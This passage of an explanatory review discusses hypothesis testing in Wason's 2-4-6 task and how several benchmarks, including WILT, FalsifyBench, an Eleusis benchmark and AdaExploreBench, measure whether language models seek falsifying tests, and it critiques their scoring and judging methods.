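| Three even numbers | Partly right | 1, 3, 5 doesn't fit, which refutes the guess | 4, 6, 2 fits, which refutes the guess |
| Consecutive even numbers, increasing | Too broad | 1, 3, 5 doesn't fit, which refutes the guess | 2, 4, 7 doesn't fit, and no negative test will |
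| Decreasing numbers | Entirely wrong | 6, 8, 10 doesn't fit, which refutes the guess | 9, 5, 1 fits, which refutes the guess |
| Increasing by two | Right | 6, 8, 10 fits | 2, 4, 7 doesn't fit |

The fourth case can't occur in Wason's task, because 2, 4, 6 fits both the guess and the rule. His task is an example of the first case, the only one in which refuting a wrong guess requires a negative test.

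Klayman and Ha also show that positive tests are often the better choice. Suppose that 100 of 600 possible triples fit the rule, and that the guess also covers 100, of which 70 are correct. A positive test chosen at random refutes the guess 30 times in 100. The guess also misses 30 triples that fit the rule, but these are scattered among the 500 outside the guess, so a negative test succeeds only 6% of the time. In general, if the guess covers the same share t of all cases as the rule does, then

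chance that a positive test refutes = chance that a negative test refutes × (1 − t)/t

Positive tests are therefore more useful whenever the rule covers less than half of all cases. The formula doesn't apply to Wason's 2-4-6 task because "increasing by two" covers far fewer triples than "increasing". But a solver can't know that in advance, and positive testing may work well in other tasks even though it fails in this one.

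### Number rules for language models

The Numberwang pilot of late 2024 tested whether 11 models could work out ten rules about lists of whole numbers, such as "there are no repeated numbers". For each rule, a model saw three lists that fitted it and could then test five lists per round for up to 19 rounds. Claude 3.6 Sonnet found four of the rules, o1-preview found three, and the other nine models found one or none. The models often failed to look for counterexamples, even though the prompt told them to. The smaller models also often gave answers in a format the software couldn't read, so some failures had nothing to do with induction.

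*WILT* (Banatt, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) tests whether a model can work out 50 rules about three numbers. For each rule, the model starts without an example, can test up to 30 triples, and then has one guess. The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, found 14 rules. For another ten, it found an important part of the rule but got the details wrong. For example, it answered x < y < z when equal numbers were also allowed, which testing 2, 2, 4 would have revealed.

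Some models failed to keep track of their earlier tests. DeepSeek-V2.5 used about 27 tests per rule, and almost ten of them were repeats, although the prompt required a new test each time.

Even if a model chooses its 30 tests well, it can't check for every exception, such as "increasing, but the first number isn't 12", so it still has to prefer the simpler rule, as it would with a fixed sequence.

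Banatt and colleagues separated choosing tests from drawing conclusions by giving each model the tests and results that another model had collected, without the reasoning behind them. o1-mini found 13 of 50 rules with its own tests and 19 with those of a GPT-4o model. This suggests that poor tests were holding it back, but 19 was the best result among many pairings, and a difference of six rules could easily be chance.

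In *Failing to Falsify*, Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models, counting three Qwen models twice because each ran both with and without written reasoning. Each model played 80 games. Before every test, the model had to state its current guess, so the researchers could see whether the test fit that guess (a positive test) or didn't (a negative test). Models that used more negative tests tended to find more rules.

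They also tried two prompts based on methods that help people. One tells the model to build a triple that is opposite to the last one in some respect. The other labels triples DAX if they fit the rule and MED if they don't, and asks for a rule for each label. In an earlier experiment that Klayman and Ha describe, these labels greatly improved people's results, although people used even fewer negative tests. The participants treated DAX and MED as two rules and ran positive tests of both.

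The prompts raised average success from 42% to 56%, the averages given in the abstract, for the six models that reasoned before answering. The five that didn't reason averaged 19% with the ordinary prompt, 25% with the opposites prompt and only 13% with DAX and MED.

Two other results complicate the confirmation-bias explanation. With written reasoning, all three Qwen models found more rules, but a smaller share of their tests were negative. Qwen3-32B's success rate rose from 33% to 41%, while its ratio of negative to positive tests fell from 0.50 to 0.14. With the ordinary prompt, GPT-4o found the rule in 11% of games, always with its first guess, before testing anything, so those successes reflect which rules it was already likely to guess.

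### Words instead of numbers

*FALSIFYBENCH* (Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi, 2026) replaced the numbers with word categories, because models have very likely read about the 2-4-6 task in training and because nested categories make it easy to recreate the case where the first guess is too narrow. A game might start with a pocketed bat, a skimmer (a bird) and a tarsier, all vertebrates, when the hidden rule is "animals". A player who guesses "vertebrates" and keeps naming vertebrates will never learn that the rule is broader, but naming three insects would reveal it.

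Twelve models each played 100 games of up to 20 turns:

| Model | Games won | Share of positive tests |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Chat | 75% | 27% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 68% | – |
| GLM-5 | 58% | – |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, the best without reasoning | 41% | 66% to 82% for models of this type |
| GPT-5-Nano | 12% | – |

The rank correlation between a model's share of positive tests and its success rate was −0.78. With only twelve models, this could just mean that strong models are better at everything. A second analysis is more convincing because it used all 1,200 games and allowed for differences between models. It also found that games with more positive tests were much less likely to end in success.

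The result doesn't show that negative tests are better in general, because the researchers built the games so that the first guess would usually be too narrow. They checked this by having GPT-5-Mini, one of the players, compare the guess with the rule at every test. For almost every model, the guess was too narrow in more than half of the tests.

A model could also win without good tests, because a wrong guess only used up a turn and the hidden rules were all very broad categories (animals, artifacts, body parts, food and plants). It could guess "vertebrates", then "animals", and win without ever running a negative test.

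Words can also be ambiguous because a rule could concern spelling instead of meaning. GPT-5.2-Chat considered at least one spelling rule, such as one about first letters or the number of vowels, in 92% of the games it lost. It may have turned to spelling because it was already stuck, so considering these rules did not necessarily cause the losses.

### A model as its own judge

In FalsifyBench, the same model acts as player and judge in separate conversations. The player proposes words and guesses the rule, and the judge, which is given the rule, responds. The judge can mislead the player by wrongly rejecting a word, or end the game too early by accepting a vague guess. If the model makes the same mistake about a word in both roles, the error will go undetected during the game.

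To measure these errors, a human annotator checked one test answer and one verdict on a guess from each game. Most models agreed with the annotator 85% to 95% of the time. Agreement corrected for chance, on a scale where 1 is perfect, ranged from 0.34 for Mistral Small's verdicts on guesses to 0.98 for GPT-5.2-Chat. GPT-5.2-Chat's score of 75% is therefore fairly trustworthy, but Mistral Small's score is less so.

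Bertolazzi and colleagues found no clear difference in success between games with and without a detected error, and concluded that the players' strategies mattered much more than the errors. But the check probably missed most of the games with errors. If one answer in ten were wrong, independently of the others, a game with ten tests would contain an error 65% of the time (1 − 0.9¹⁰), but checking one answer would find an error only 10% of the time. Many games in the "no error" group would then contain errors, which would hide any effect.

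Numberwang had a similar weakness. Claude 3.6 Sonnet, which scored best, also checked the test lists and marked every model's final answers, including its own. This is avoidable with number rules, because ordinary code can check, for example, whether a list is in increasing order.

### Deciding when to stop

A player who can guess as often as it likes doesn't have to know when it has enough evidence. In the games of Jhaveri and colleagues, the model stated a guess every turn, and the game counted as a success if any of them was right. Louapre (2026), in *Can LLMs Play the Game of Science?*, made guessing costly. His benchmark uses Eleusis, a card game from the 1950s in which players try to discover a secret rule about which cards they may play, such as "colours must alternate". The model plays one card per turn from a hand of twelve and learns whether the rule allows it. It can also announce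 a rule. A round lasts up to 30 turns, and the score is

31 − turns used − 2 × wrong announcements

Suppose a model assigns probability p to its rule being right. Announcing the rule now instead of a turn later saves one point if it is right and loses two if it is wrong. The expected gain is p − 2(1 − p), so the model should announce when p is above two thirds.

The twelve models each played 78 rounds, three for each of 26 rules. Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest average score, 17.0. GPT-5.2 found the rule in 95% of rounds, more than any other model, but scored only about 15. On average it held the right rule for 3.5 turns before announcing it. Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek R1 announced rules too early, and many were wrong.

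Louapre measures this with a boldness index, the points lost to wrong announcements minus the points lost to waiting. GPT-5.2's index is about −3, meaning it lost more points to waiting. The index shows which kind of loss was larger, but not the total lost. Gemini 3 Flash, at its low reasoning setting, lost about two points each way, so its index is near zero even though it lost about four points in total, as GPT-5.2 did.

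All the models were overconfident. When they reported 80% confidence in a rule, they were often right only about 20% of the time, and announcing a rule with a 20% chance of being right loses 1.4 points on average. Most of them announced a rule only at 80% confidence or higher, which limited their losses.

The scoring also sensibly accepts rules that the player cannot distinguish from the true one. If the rule is "same colour as the previous card" and the first card is red, only red cards can follow, so "only red cards" is just as good an answer. A language model translates the player's rule into code, and Louapre accepts the rule if it allows the same cards as the true rule in 100 simulated continuations of the game.

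### People and newer models

Louapre had no human results for comparison, and Wason's figures are a poor substitute. Wason's students had one rule to find and a misleading first example. He also measured negative testing differently, comparing each reason a student gave with all the triples that followed, while Jhaveri and colleagues compare each triple from a language model only with the guess stated just before it. One successful student never wrote a triple that broke the reason she gave for it. She tried even numbers increasing by two, then by four, then decreasing, and so on until she reached the rule. Her changes of mind raise her score on Wason's measure, but if her reasons counted as her guesses, all her tests would be positive on the newer measure.

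*Playing ZendoWorld* (2026) allows a better comparison because people and AI agents play six of the same tasks. They build scenes from coloured blocks, pyramids and wedges to find a hidden rule, and must predict whether each scene fits the rule before they hear the answer. The prediction shows whether a test was positive or negative, so no one has to interpret the player's reasons.

An average score can also misrepresent how people perform. In *HERO'S JOURNEY*, the text game about defeating opponents, the human players fell into two groups. Those who worked out the rule usually succeeded by about their second attempt, and those who missed it did poorly.

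*AdaExploreBench* (Wang, Lai and colleagues, 2026) reports the most recent results, on a harder kind of task. A model must choose one of four actions for cases in fields such as finance or healthcare. The best action depends on a hidden rule that changes without warning partway through, and the model can try out cases of its own before it has to decide. On a scale where random choices score 0% and perfect ones 100%, Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 67.3%, GPT-6 Sol 61.9% and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash 52.9%. DeepSeek tried the most cases, 113 on average compared with 88 for Gemini, so the number of tests alone doesn't explain the ranking.

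The average score of the eight models rose by 6.2 points when the rule stayed the same, and by 9.4 points when the rule still changed but the models could look back at the cases they had already decided. The researchers conclude that models reason well from evidence but are bad at gathering it. The second comparison doesn't quite show that, because the models saw the old cases in addition to their own tests, so the gain may simply come from having more evidence. Giving one model the tests that another had chosen, as in WILT, would be a fairer comparison.
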